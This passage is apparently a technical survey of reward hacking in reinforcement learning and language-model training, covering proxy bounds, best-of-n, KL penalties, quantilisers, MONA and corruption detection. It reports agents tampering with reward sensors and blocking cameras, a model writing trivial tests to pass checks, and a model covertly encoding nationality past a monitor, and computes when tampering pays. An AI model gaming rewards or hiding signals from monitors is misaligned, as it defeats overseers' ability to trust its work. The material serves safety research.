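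In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 in true reward. If the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen. If the robot can randomise, the first proxy is hackable too. Cleaning all three rooms 45% of the time and otherwise doing nothing earns 1.35 in true reward but 0.9 by the proxy. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 by both measures, so the proxy ranks it higher even though its true reward is lower.

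A language model can't represent every distribution over 10^500 answers, so the theorem about all stochastic policies doesn't strictly apply to it. But even if an unhackable proxy exists, a reward model learned from data may still be hackable.

However, a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Under the definition, a proxy is hackable if a harmful step exists, even if training would never take that step or the harm would be small. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is "arguably too strict".

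In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied how often the harm appears in practice by training agents on nine misspecified proxies in four simulated environments. They varied the agents' capabilities, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned less true reward, and in four of these the drop was sudden. For example, in a traffic simulation, agents with larger networks stopped a car from merging onto a motorway. This raised the average speed, which was the proxy, but left the car's passengers stuck. These failures occurred even though most of the proxies had a strong positive correlation with the true reward.

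### One lucky comparison

A learned reward can go wrong even if the people who supply the data judge sensibly on average. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) shows this with a three-armed example. Arm one is worth 1 and arm three is worth 0. In one version, arm two is also worth 1.

The learner has a fixed dataset of N comparisons between pairs of arms. Each comparison is between arms one and two with probability 1 − 1/N, and between arms one and three with probability 1/N. People's preferences follow the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which arm a beats arm b with probability

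1 / ( 1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))) ).

Arm three therefore appears once on average, however large N is. The probability that it appears exactly once is

(1 − 1/N)^(N−1) ≥ 1/e ≈ 0.37.

In a single comparison, arm three beats arm one with probability 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27. The probability that the dataset compares arm three only once, and that arm three wins by luck, is therefore at least 0.37 × 0.27 ≈ 0.10.

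Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. On this dataset, its objective keeps improving as arm three becomes more likely relative to arm one, because arm three has never lost to arm one. The policies in the example have the form π(a) ∝ e^θ(a), with each parameter θ(a) between 0 and 1, so DPO raises θ for arm three to 1.

If the initial model picks each of the two good arms 42% of the time and arm three 16%, training makes all three equally likely. The true reward falls from 0.84 to 0.67, even though the learner in the proof has the best parameters for arms one and two. The KL divergence between the trained and initial policies is only about 0.1 nats, so keeping it small doesn't rule out this failure. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that three related methods fail in this bandit or a close variant, including one with a stronger divergence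 penalty.

More data doesn't help in this example only because arm three becomes rarer as the dataset grows. If arm three appeared in a fixed 1% of comparisons, 10,000 comparisons would include it about 100 times, and its losses would outweigh its lucky wins. Still, the example fits language models fairly well, because a larger dataset also covers more kinds of answer and leaves many of them with only one comparison.

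When many arms are rarely compared, at least one is almost certain to win by luck. If 100 worthless arms are each compared with arm one once on average, about ten of them will have a single comparison and win it. The chance that none does is roughly 1 in 30,000. A learner that looks for the highest score then has several worthless arms it could pick.

The error begins as noise, and further comparisons of arm three would average it out. But once developers train a reward model on the dataset, it gives arm three the same inflated score every time, so the error becomes corruption rather than noise for the policy that learns from these scores.

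Conversely, a good arm that is rarely compared may lose its only comparison, and training then makes the model less likely to pick it. In Rashidinejad and Tian's example, the model's probability of picking the only good arm falls from 58% to 33%.

Rashidinejad and Tian's remedy for the first mistake, POWER, evaluates a policy using an unfavourable reward function that still fits the comparisons. In practice, it includes a term that makes the preferred answers in the dataset more likely. Arm one has won many comparisons and arm three only one, so this term outweighs the lucky win if N and the term's weight are large enough. POWER doesn't prevent the second mistake, so they add *dynamic labels*, which weaken the influence of rarely compared pairs and keep the model's preferences within those pairs close to where they began.

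Experiments tested the combined method on Llama-3-8B models with preference datasets of about 7,000 and 61,000 comparisons. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the combined method had a win rate of 21.5% in one setting and 41.5% in another, while DPO had 10.0% and 38.4%. One competitor did better elsewhere, reaching 35.8% where the combined method reached 34.8%. These win rates measure the general quality of answers, so they don't show how much of the gain came from avoiding lucky comparisons.

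### What a correlation guarantees

Designers can check a proxy on existing kinds of behaviour, even if they can't check it everywhere. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore define a good proxy as one that correlates with the true reward over samples from the base distribution. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base. Their main theorem bounds how far a policy can move from the base before reward hacking becomes possible.

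For a bandit, let z(a) be the true reward of arm a measured in standard deviations above or below the base's average, and let z-hat(a) be the same for the proxy. Their correlation under the base is ρ. A policy π then gains

G = Σ_a π(a)·z(a) in true reward and G-hat = Σ_a π(a)·z-hat(a) by the proxy.

The quantity e(a) = z-hat(a) − ρ·z(a) is the part of the proxy that doesn't track the true reward. Under the base, its average is 0 and its variance is

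1 + ρ² − 2ρ·ρ = 1 − ρ².

Because the average is 0, subtracting B from π doesn't change the following sum:

G-hat − ρG = Σ_a π(a)·e(a) = Σ_a ( π(a) − B(a) )·e(a).

We can write each term as √B(a)·e(a) times (π(a) − B(a))/√B(a). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a sum of products is at most the product of the two root sums of squares, so

G-hat − ρG ≤ √(1 − ρ²) · √χ²,

where

χ² = Σ_a ( π(a) − B(a) )² / B(a) = Σ_a π(a)²/B(a) − 1

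is the *chi-squared divergence* between the policy and the base. Rearranging gives the guarantee:

G ≥ [ G-hat − √( (1 − ρ²)·χ² ) ] / ρ.

As with Taylor's bound, the policy may not use arms that the base never picks.

A quantiliser makes the best-scoring fraction α of the base 1/α times as likely, so its chi-squared divergence is 1/α − 1. For α = 0.1, this is 9, and its square root is 3. If the proxy's scores follow a normal distribution under the base, the top tenth averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.9, the true gain is at least

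( 1.75 − 0.436 × 3 ) / 0.9 ≈ 0.5

standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, the lower limit is −1.7, so the quantiliser might do much worse than the base.

| α | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain, correlation 0.9 | Guaranteed true gain, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.14 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.59 | −0.66 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.50 | −1.7 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 0.18 | −3.4 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | −1.9 | −11.9 |

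The proxy gain rises slowly as α shrinks, while √χ² grows roughly as 1/√α. With a correlation of 0.9, the guarantee is therefore strongest near α = 0.2 and disappears well before α reaches 0.01.

These are worst cases. If the true and proxy rewards were jointly normal, the true gain would be ρ times the proxy gain, or about 0.88 for α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5. The bound is lower because it covers the case where all the errors lie among the top-scoring arms, from which the quantiliser samples.

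A gentler policy can improve on the base even if the correlation is weak. Let each arm's probability change in proportion to its score:

π(a) = B(a) · ( 1 + ε·z-hat(a) ).

Its true gain is exactly

G = ε · Σ_a B(a)·z-hat(a)·z(a) = ε·ρ,

which is positive whenever the correlation is. The drawback is that ε can't be large, since no probability may fall below zero. If the worst arm scores three standard deviations below average, ε is at most 1/3. With a correlation of 0.5, the true gain is then at most 0.17 standard deviations.

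This argument applies to a single prompt. Across many prompts, a reward model may correlate well with the true reward only because both are higher for easy prompts, and such a correlation does not measure how well the model compares two answers to the same prompt. Laidlaw and colleagues give examples with several contexts in which their guarantee is never positive, even though some policy improves both rewards. Designers also have to estimate ρ, which requires trustworthy judgements of the base model's answers.

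### Best-of-n as a density cap

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n draws from the base model, can return answer y only if y is among those draws, so

π(y) ≤ n · B(y).

This is the density cap of a quantiliser with α = 1/n, so by Taylor's bound the expected harm is at most n times that of the base.

The chi-squared divergence is smaller than the quantiliser's, because best-of-n reaches its cap only for the very best answers. Suppose there are no ties, and a share u of the base's answers score below y. Best-of-n then makes y n·u^(n−1) times as likely, and

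χ² = ∫₀¹ n²·u^(2n−2) du − 1 = n²/(2n − 1) − 1.

For n = 10, this is about 4.3. The best of ten normally distributed scores averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.9, the guaranteed true gain is therefore about 0.71, compared with 0.50 for the quantiliser with the same cap. At n = 100, the lower limit on the true gain is −0.6, so a gain is no longer guaranteed.

With best-of-n sampling, the true reward can rise and then collapse as n grows. Suppose 40% of the base model's answers are correct, and one in a thousand is wrong but uses a trick that gets the highest score. All other wrong answers score below the correct ones. Best-of-n then returns a correct answer if it draws at least one correct answer and none that use the trick, which happens with probability 0.999^n − 0.599^n.

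| n | Chance of returning the trick | Chance of returning a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | almost 1 | below 0.0001 |

The average score never falls as n grows, so the scores alone don't show when more samples make the results worse. Someone who tested only up to n = 10 would conclude that more samples are better.

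Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, observed the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems for schoolchildren. They used a reward model to rank answers from several base models. As n grew, accuracy first rose above that of the base models and then declined, while the average reward-model score stayed high.

### Why a KL penalty can miss a rare answer

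Gao and colleagues had already found this pattern in training in 2022. Performance on the true objective starts to fall if the KL divergence from the original model grows too large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that keeping the divergence small is not enough to protect true performance against some kinds of error, although the earlier result suggests that it would be.

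Take an answer that the base model gives once in a million times. Raising its probability to 0.01, and lowering all the others slightly to make room, changes the KL divergence by

0.01 · ln(0.01/10⁻⁶) + 0.99 · ln(0.99) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 ≈ 0.08 nats.

The chi-squared divergence is

0.01²/10⁻⁶ + 0.99² − 1 ≈ 100.

The answer is now 10,000 times as likely. The two measures differ so much because KL uses the logarithm of this ratio, while chi-squared uses the ratio itself. A density cap of 100 would rule out the change.

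The best policies under the two penalties differ in the same way. With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, whereas with a chi-squared penalty the factor grows linearly, as in the gentle policy with ε above.

Suppose the factor is proportional to e^(z-hat/3) under the KL penalty and to 1 + z-hat/3 under the chi-squared penalty. The two are nearly equal for scores close to the average. But if the reward model overrates an answer by 40 standard deviations, and that answer starts with a probability of one in a million, its probability rises to about 14 in a million under the chi-squared penalty and to more than a third under the KL penalty.

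Kwa and colleagues prove a general version for *heavy-tailed* scores, whose extreme values are more common than under any exponential distribution. For such scores, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. They prove this with a policy that makes very high scores slightly more common. For example, if a base answer scores above t with probability 1/t³, the policy could raise that probability to 1/t.

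| Score threshold t | Base probability | New probability | Rise in average score | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | about 1.5 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁴ | about 1.5 | 0.002 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | about 1.5 | 0.00003 | 1,000,000 |

The average score rises by the same amount in each row, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. If the high scores are errors, the true reward hardly changes, because the policy gives its usual answers almost all the time. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The catastrophe here is that optimisation achieves nothing, and the outcome would be worse if the rare answers were also dangerous.

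The result depends on how heavy the tails are. If the scores are light-tailed, the average score can rise only slightly when the KL divergence is small. If the errors are also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the expected true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues say the errors are probably not independent of the true reward in practice.

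Bounded rewards can't be heavy-tailed. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, as in the model of Everitt and colleagues, Pinsker's inequality implies that a KL divergence of 0.08 can change the average of any reward by at most √(0.08/2) = 0.2. A rare answer can still become 10,000 times more likely at that KL divergence.

To see which case applies to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a language model were close to normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify.

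They also searched directly for strings with very high scores. The highest-scoring string they found was so improbable under the language model that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03, so a KL penalty would have prevented this kind of exploit in these models. The tests don't rule out heavy-tailed errors in other reward models, and light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too.

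Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties in preference training. They used a large reward model in place of the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with each penalty at its best strength.

| Training | True reward | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no further training | 16.37 | – |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
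| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Chi-squared gave a reward 0.13 higher than KL, but this difference is small compared with the variation between runs under the KL penalty, so it is weak evidence that chi-squared is better on reward. Results under chi-squared did vary less from run to run. Developers might do worse in practice because they couldn't use the true reward to find the best penalty strength. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that enough optimisation could exploit the large reward model, so it was an imperfect substitute for the true reward.

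### Pessimism about uncertain scores

Huang and colleagues ask how well any method can do if it can only sample from the base model and look at the scores. They measure the reward model's error by its root mean squared error under the base, ε_RM, and compare the method with some good policy π*. What matters about π* is its *coverage*,

C = Σ_y π*(y)²/B(y),

which is one more than its chi-squared divergence from the base. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the scores of π*'s answers are wrong by at most ε_RM·√C on average. Huang and colleagues prove that this is close to the best possible guarantee. For any method, and any attainable limit on coverage of at least 16, there is a case in which the method loses at least a quarter of this amount compared with π*.

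If π* always gives one answer, and the base gives that answer 1% of the time, C is 100. With an error of 0.1, the loss can be at least 0.25, because a reward model with a small average error can still be very wrong about that answer. For example, a reward model that is wrong by 1 on that answer and right everywhere else has a root mean squared error of √(0.01 × 1²) = 0.1.

Best-of-n can come close to this limit if n is well chosen and π*'s answers are never too rare under the base model. It fails under weaker coverage conditions. Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, which draws n answers and accepts or rejects them at random so that the result approximately follows the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. Drawing more answers improves the approximation but doesn't push the method beyond that policy.

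In the GSM8K experiment, the method's average score levelled off as n grew, and its accuracy didn't decline. The strength of the penalty determines where the score levels off. If the penalty is too weak, the method may still favour overrated answers, though extra computation won't make the problem steadily worse.

A different approach is to lower the scores that seem least certain. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) measures uncertainty by how much several value estimates disagree and by how much human annotators disagree. The agent gives less weight to rewards for which either disagreement is high. In grid worlds and simulated robot control, Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking than with nine other methods. Safety violations stayed near zero when Singha added 10% to 30% noise to the annotations.

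These results may not carry over to language models, because the experiments used three simulated annotators and much simpler tasks. The method also assumes that reward errors tend to be larger where the measured uncertainty is higher.

That assumption is reasonable for the lucky arm in Rashidinejad and Tian's example. The arm won its only comparison, which an arm with a true win rate of just 5% would do one time in twenty. A cautious learner that rates each arm by a 95% lower confidence limit on its win rate would therefore rate this arm at 0.05 and avoid it.

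But suppose people consistently overrate confident answers, and a worthless but confident answer has won 900 of 1,000 comparisons. The same lower limit is then about 0.88, and several models trained on the data would all rate the answer highly, so the cautious learner would choose it.

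## What changes when actions have long-run consequences?

A language model that answers a single prompt can exploit an error in its score, but its answer doesn't cause the error or affect the next prompt. An agent that acts over many steps can cause errors in its measured reward and influence which states it reaches later. It can give up reward now to reach a state where the measured reward is too high, or to make the measured reward too high in every state.

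### Tampering as an investment

Suppose a robot's honest work earns 0.9 per step, in both observed and true reward. The robot can also spend one step disabling its reward sensor. That step earns nothing, but from then on the sensor shows 1 in every step, while the true reward is 0. Over H steps, the robot's total observed reward is

0.9·H if it works and H − 1 if it tampers in the first step.

Tampering therefore pays if H is more than 10.

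| Steps | Observed reward, working | Observed reward, tampering | True reward, working | True reward, tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 11 | 9.9 | 10 | 9.9 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 900 | 0 |

In general, if the set-up takes k steps without reward and raises the reading from r to m, the break-even length is

H = k·m / (m − r).

If tampering took five steps to set up here, it would need more than 50 steps to earn more total reward than honest work. If honest work earned only 0.5 and the set-up took one step, tampering would be ahead after two steps, so tampering is most attractive where the honest task earns little reward.

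Many algorithms have no fixed end point and instead multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, for some γ below 1. Working is then worth 0.9/(1 − γ) and tampering γ/(1 − γ), so tampering is worth more if γ is above 0.9. A lower γ would remove this incentive, but an agent that ignores the distant future also can't learn tasks that take a long time.

A bandit learner would try the sensor-disabling arm once, get a reading of 0 and stop choosing it. The REALab results are consistent with this, since ordinary reinforcement learners tampered far more often than agents that optimised one step at a time.

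The agent still has to discover the set-up. If each step offers four moves and the set-up needs five particular moves in a row, a random attempt succeeds on average once in 1,024 tries. If it needs ten, a random attempt succeeds about once in a million. Training can therefore run for a long time without any sign of tampering. But an agent that can predict the effects of its actions may find the set-up without relying on luck.

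If the state of a CRMDP includes the condition of the sensor, a grid of 25 tiles has 50 states, because each tile appears once with a working sensor and once with a broken one. The corruption function is fixed again, but up to half the states are now corrupt. The threshold agent of Everitt and colleagues begins by walking at random until it has visited every state. It can reach the broken-sensor states only by breaking the sensor, and if the damage is permanent, it can never return to the working-sensor states. Their guarantee excludes this case because it requires that the agent can get from any state to any other.

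### How the density cap compounds

Taylor's density cap limits how much likelier a quantiliser makes a single choice. If an agent quantilises each of H steps separately, the caps multiply:

probability of a sequence ≤ (1/α)^H × its probability under the base.

With α = 0.5 and 20 steps, the factor is 2^20 = 1,048,576.

An agent can reach this limit. Suppose the base tosses a coin to choose between two actions at every step, and one of them always has a slightly higher reading. A quantiliser with α = 0.5 picks that action every time, exactly as a maximiser would. Over 20 steps, it is certain to follow a sequence that the base follows about once in a million runs.

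The caps don't compound if the harm of each step depends only on that step and no step affects the next. Expected harm is then at most twice the base's at each step, and so at most twice in total. Compounding becomes dangerous when harm requires several steps, as disabling a sensor might, or when early steps lead to situations that the base rarely reaches.

Alternatively, the agent can rank complete plans by their total observed reward and pick one from the best half, in proportion to their base probabilities. No plan then becomes more than twice as likely as it was under the base, however long it is. To get the same protection when choosing step by step, the agent would have to keep the best α^(1/H) of the options at each step. With α = 1/2 and H = 20 steps, it would discard only the worst 3.4% each time.

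| Steps | Cap on a plan, each step at α = 0.5 | Cap on a plan, whole plans at α = 0.5 | Fraction to keep at each step for a total cap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 32 | 2 | 0.87 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 2 | 0.966 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 2 | 0.993 |

Carey's experiments ranked whole episodes in this way. In one, the goal was for a car between two hills to reach a finish line quickly, but the observed reward was how far right the car was. An ordinary learner parked on the right-hand hill. The quantiliser was a small network that imitated the best of 901 recorded drives. Because the network picks each action from the current situation, it can join the start of one drive to the end of another, so the cap on recorded drives doesn't strictly apply to it.

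Quantilising whole plans also limits what the agent can achieve. People's ordinary behaviour would almost never produce a complete plan for curing a currently incurable disease, and an α small enough to select one would make the cap too loose to be useful. A long chain of moderately good steps can reach plans that no person would have produced, but without a useful cap on the plan as a whole.

### Sampling states instead of policies

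Ranking whole policies brings back the problem of shared corrupt states. Suppose an agent can't stay put. It can alternate between a corrupt state, which reads 1 but is worth 0, and any of 100 neighbours that are correctly worth 0. It can also circle in one of nine honest loops, each made up of two states worth 0.5. All 109 policies have an average observed reward of 0.5, but a random pick among them has an expected true reward of only

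0.5 × 9/109 ≈ 0.04.

Everitt and colleagues repair this by sampling a state first and then a policy that gets reward there. If d_π(s) is the long-run share of time that policy π spends in state s, the state contributes d_π(s)·r-hat(s) to the policy's average observed reward. A set of states S_i *supports* a policy π_i at level δ if each state in the set contributes at least δ/|S_i|, where |S_i| is the number of states in the set. The agent then

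1. estimates these contributions for every policy that chooses its actions from the current state alone,
2. selects supporting sets that don't overlap and together cover as many states as possible,
3. picks one of the covered states at random,
4. follows the policy whose set contains that state.

In the example, let δ be 0.5. Both states of an honest loop contribute 0.25, so both belong to the loop's supporting set. The corrupt state contributes 0.5 to each of its 100 policies, but it can belong to only one set, and its neighbours contribute nothing. The sets cover 18 honest states and one corrupt state, so the expected true reward is 0.5 × 18/19 ≈ 0.47, more than ten times as much as before.

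The general guarantee follows from a short calculation. Let N be the number of covered states. The agent follows policy π_i with probability |S_i|/N, and each corrupt state in S_i removes at most δ/|S_i| from the reward that the set guarantees. The expected loss from one corrupt state is therefore at most

(|S_i|/N) · (δ/|S_i|) = δ/N.

If at most q states are corrupt, the agent's true reward per step is at least δ·(1 − q/N). The agent is more likely to follow a policy that draws reward from many states, and a single corrupt state does less damage to such a policy.

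Everitt and colleagues state the result, their Theorem 28, as a limit on regret of

1 − δ·(1 − q/N),

which they admit can be weak. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 when it hands over a parcel and nothing during the nine steps between deliveries. No policy then averages more than 0.1, so δ can't exceed 0.1 either. With 20 delivery points, one of them corrupt, the limit on regret is 1 − 0.1 × 19/20 = 0.905. But every policy has a regret of at most 0.1 in this environment, so the theorem's limit is useless. The proof compares the agent with a policy that earns 1 in every step, which no robot could do here. The guarantee on true reward, 0.095 out of a possible 0.1, is much more informative.

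The theorem also has a technical problem, because it assumes that the long-run distribution of each fixed policy doesn't depend on the starting state. Taken literally, this excludes any environment with at least two states where the agent can always stay put, since an agent that never moves remains where it started. The proof needs the assumption only for the policies the agent may end up following, so it still works for policies that travel to a place and then stay there.

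Computation is the larger obstacle, since the agent has to evaluate every policy, and even a small grid has far too many. Everitt and colleagues offer the definition for theoretical purposes only. They speculate that in the boat race, where circling earned only about 20% more than racing, an agent that accepted a loss of about that size in observed reward could choose among many ways of winning.

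### Capping the time spent in each state

*Quantilal control* applies the density cap to the share of time that a policy spends in each state. Let σ be a trusted reference policy, which takes the place of the base distribution, and let d_π(s) now give less weight to later steps. A quantilal policy maximises

average observed reward − η · max_s [ d_π(s) / d_σ(s) ],

where η is the designers' limit on how much hidden harm per step the reference policy causes on average. By the same reasoning as for Taylor's bound, a policy that spends at most c times as long in any state causes at most c·η in hidden harm. The formula therefore gives a lower limit on the policy's true reward, provided that the observed reward leaves out only harms.

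Suppose the reference policy keeps the household robot in the shower 1% of the time, at work 49% and idle 50%. The observed rewards for these states are 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and only the shower's is wrong, because its true reward is 0. The hidden harm under the reference policy is 0.01 per step, so we set η to 0.01. If the robot can divide its time freely, the best choice is to spend 2% of it in the shower and 98% at work, which gives c = 2. The observed reward is then 0.902 and the guaranteed true reward is 0.902 − 0.02 = 0.882, which equals the true reward the robot collects.

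Raising c would allow more time in the shower, but each additional unit of c adds only 0.001 to the observed reward and incurs a penalty of 0.01. Many small steps can still take a robot to a place the reference policy rarely visits, but the ratio for that place then rises, and so does the penalty.

Finding such a policy doesn't require comparing all policies. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, proves that an exact solution can be found in polynomial time if the weight given to later rewards shrinks by a constant factor per step. This means the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem's description.

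The method needs a known transition rule, and it assumes that each state has its own hidden harm, which adds up over time. If harm occurs only after 20 actions in a particular order, the designers have to make the state record how far the agent has got through that sequence, and they may not know which sequences to track.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Quantilisers limit how strongly an agent can prefer one plan to another. Farquhar and colleagues change how the agent learns plans in the first place. An ordinary reinforcement learner chooses the action with the highest sum of its immediate reward and the rewards it expects later. Their method, *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval* (MONA), removes the later rewards and adds an overseer's judgement. The agent maximises

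immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects.

In the sensor example, working earns 0.9 immediately and disabling the sensor earns 0. Whether the task lasts 11 steps or 1,000, the robot works unless the overseer's approval of disabling the sensor is at least 0.9 higher than its approval of working. The overseer only has to see no good reason for the action, and doesn't have to recognise it as tampering.

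Farquhar and colleagues support this with a theorem about incentives. An ordinary learner has an incentive to control all its later states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only its current state, immediate reward and approval. The MONA agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, but not from a *multi-step reward hack*, which requires at least two steps, none sufficient alone.

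The MONA paper compared its method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered, and the program earned reward for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, for instance ones that all had the same answer, so that a trivial program could pass.

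Over ten training runs per method, ordinary training gave higher observed reward, but MONA's programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start so that it had room to improve, and they believe this affected what it explored.

Another environment was the loan task described earlier, in which summaries must not mention nationality. In the data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Over five runs, the ordinary learner scored higher than should be possible without using nationality, yet a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality gave penalties below 0.002 out of 1.

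To find out how, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications. The ordinary learner's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same. In one pair of applications, the ordinary learner described the Welsh applicant's finances more favourably than the English applicant's, although they were identical.

An accident suggests that the penalty did not teach the model to hide nationality. When Farquhar and colleagues mistakenly reversed the penalty's sign, they rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, yet it still conveyed nationality covertly. They think the original model already tended not to mention it. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can produce covert signals between steps, but weak evidence about the effects of monitoring.

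In the grid world with the camera, which Heath later extended, the result depends on the *optimisation horizon*, the number of future steps whose rewards count. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Without discounting, the second box increases the total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

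As the horizon grew, the agents went from failing at the task to doing it properly and then to blocking the camera. With accurate approval, a one-step horizon was enough for the agent to do the task properly. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good results without blocking. In the sensor example, any horizon up to ten steps would prevent tampering if approval at the end of the horizon were the same whether or not the agent tampered. But designers rarely know in advance the horizon length beyond which tampering is worthwhile.

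### What short-sighted training gives up

Suppose the robot can spend one step sharpening its tools. It earns 0 reward in that step, but both its observed and its true reward rise to 1 in every later step. Disabling the sensor produces the same observed rewards, so no rule that uses only those rewards can accept the sharpening and reject the tampering.

Approval can separate the two, but only if the overseer understands why sharp tools help. An overseer who doesn't will give the step no extra approval, and over 1,000 steps the robot loses 999 − 900 = 99 in true reward. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and MONA would probably not have learned it. In January 2025, they judged MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and advised developers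 to rely on monitoring first.

An overseer could consult better predictors, such as a prediction market, to approve more of the good but unfamiliar plans. But in the loan task, traders might notice the covert signal in a summary and correctly predict a high score, without telling the overseer that the score depends on nationality. The overseer would then approve the first step of the hack. In the extreme case, an overseer who plays out the whole episode and uses its final reward as approval has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

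MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. Designers therefore have to make the steps short enough to judge, and Farquhar and colleagues expect this to become harder as agents can do more within one step. Training that removes an incentive to hack rewards also cannot guarantee good behaviour, since a model may have acquired the tendency elsewhere.

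### Corruption that stands out from its surroundings

States also give the learner something that a plain bandit lacks, namely a notion of which options are close together. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, use this to find wrong readings without any extra feedback. They assume that the designers can supply a distance d between states such that the true reward never changes faster than the distance:

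|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

If two readings differ by more than the distance between their states, at least one of them must be wrong. To decide which, the method counts how many such conflicts each state has. It assumes that every corrupt state has more conflicts with honest states than any honest state has in total. The algorithm

1. sorts the states by their number of conflicts,
2. starts at the top and marks states as corrupt,
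3. stops at the first state that has no conflict with the unmarked ones.

One test environment is a grid of 25 tiles with a goal in the top left corner. The true reward is 10 at the goal and falls to 6 along the far edges. Two corners have a true reward of 6 but an observed reward of 11. When distance is measured by walking, each corrupt corner conflicts with eight uncorrupted tiles. The agent's starting tile conflicts with both corners, and every other uncorrupted tile has at most one conflict. The algorithm therefore marks the two corners first, then stops because the remaining observed rewards don't conflict.

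The learner can also estimate a corrupt tile's true reward. The top right corner is one step from a tile worth 7 and one step from a tile worth 6, so its true reward is between 6 and 7. Mancuso and colleagues train the agent on the lower limit, 6, which here equals the true reward.

They tested this with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on this grid and on another where the best route has to cross corrupt tiles.

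| Grid | Training reward | Observed reward | True reward | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt corners | Observed | 73 | 48 | 5,421 |
| Corrupt corners | True | 64 | 64 | 31,410 |
| Corrupt corners | Observed, with detection | 64 | 64 | 57,000 |
| Corrupt tiles on the route | Observed | 73 | 48 | 4,194 |
| Corrupt tiles on the route | True | 64 | 64 | 45,310 |
| Corrupt tiles on the route | Observed, with detection | 64 | 64 | 94,380 |

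The detecting agent matched the one trained on true reward in both grids, though it needed about twice as many episodes. Mancuso and colleagues warn that the episode counts are noisy. Their optimality proof requires a best route that avoids all corrupt states. The second grid doesn't meet this condition, so the result there suggests that the method can work in somewhat more cases than the proof covers.

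Detection depends heavily on the distance measure, however. In the grid of Everitt and colleagues, the uncorrupted goal tile is also a spike, with a reward of 0.9 surrounded by tiles worth 0.1. A distance measure that allows for the goal must therefore let the rewards of neighbouring tiles differ by 0.8. The corrupt tile differs from its empty neighbours by 0.9, so it is only just detectable. A false peak that rises gradually would escape detection. So would a sensor that sticks at 1 before the agent starts, because identical readings never conflict.

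### Rewards learned from whole trajectories

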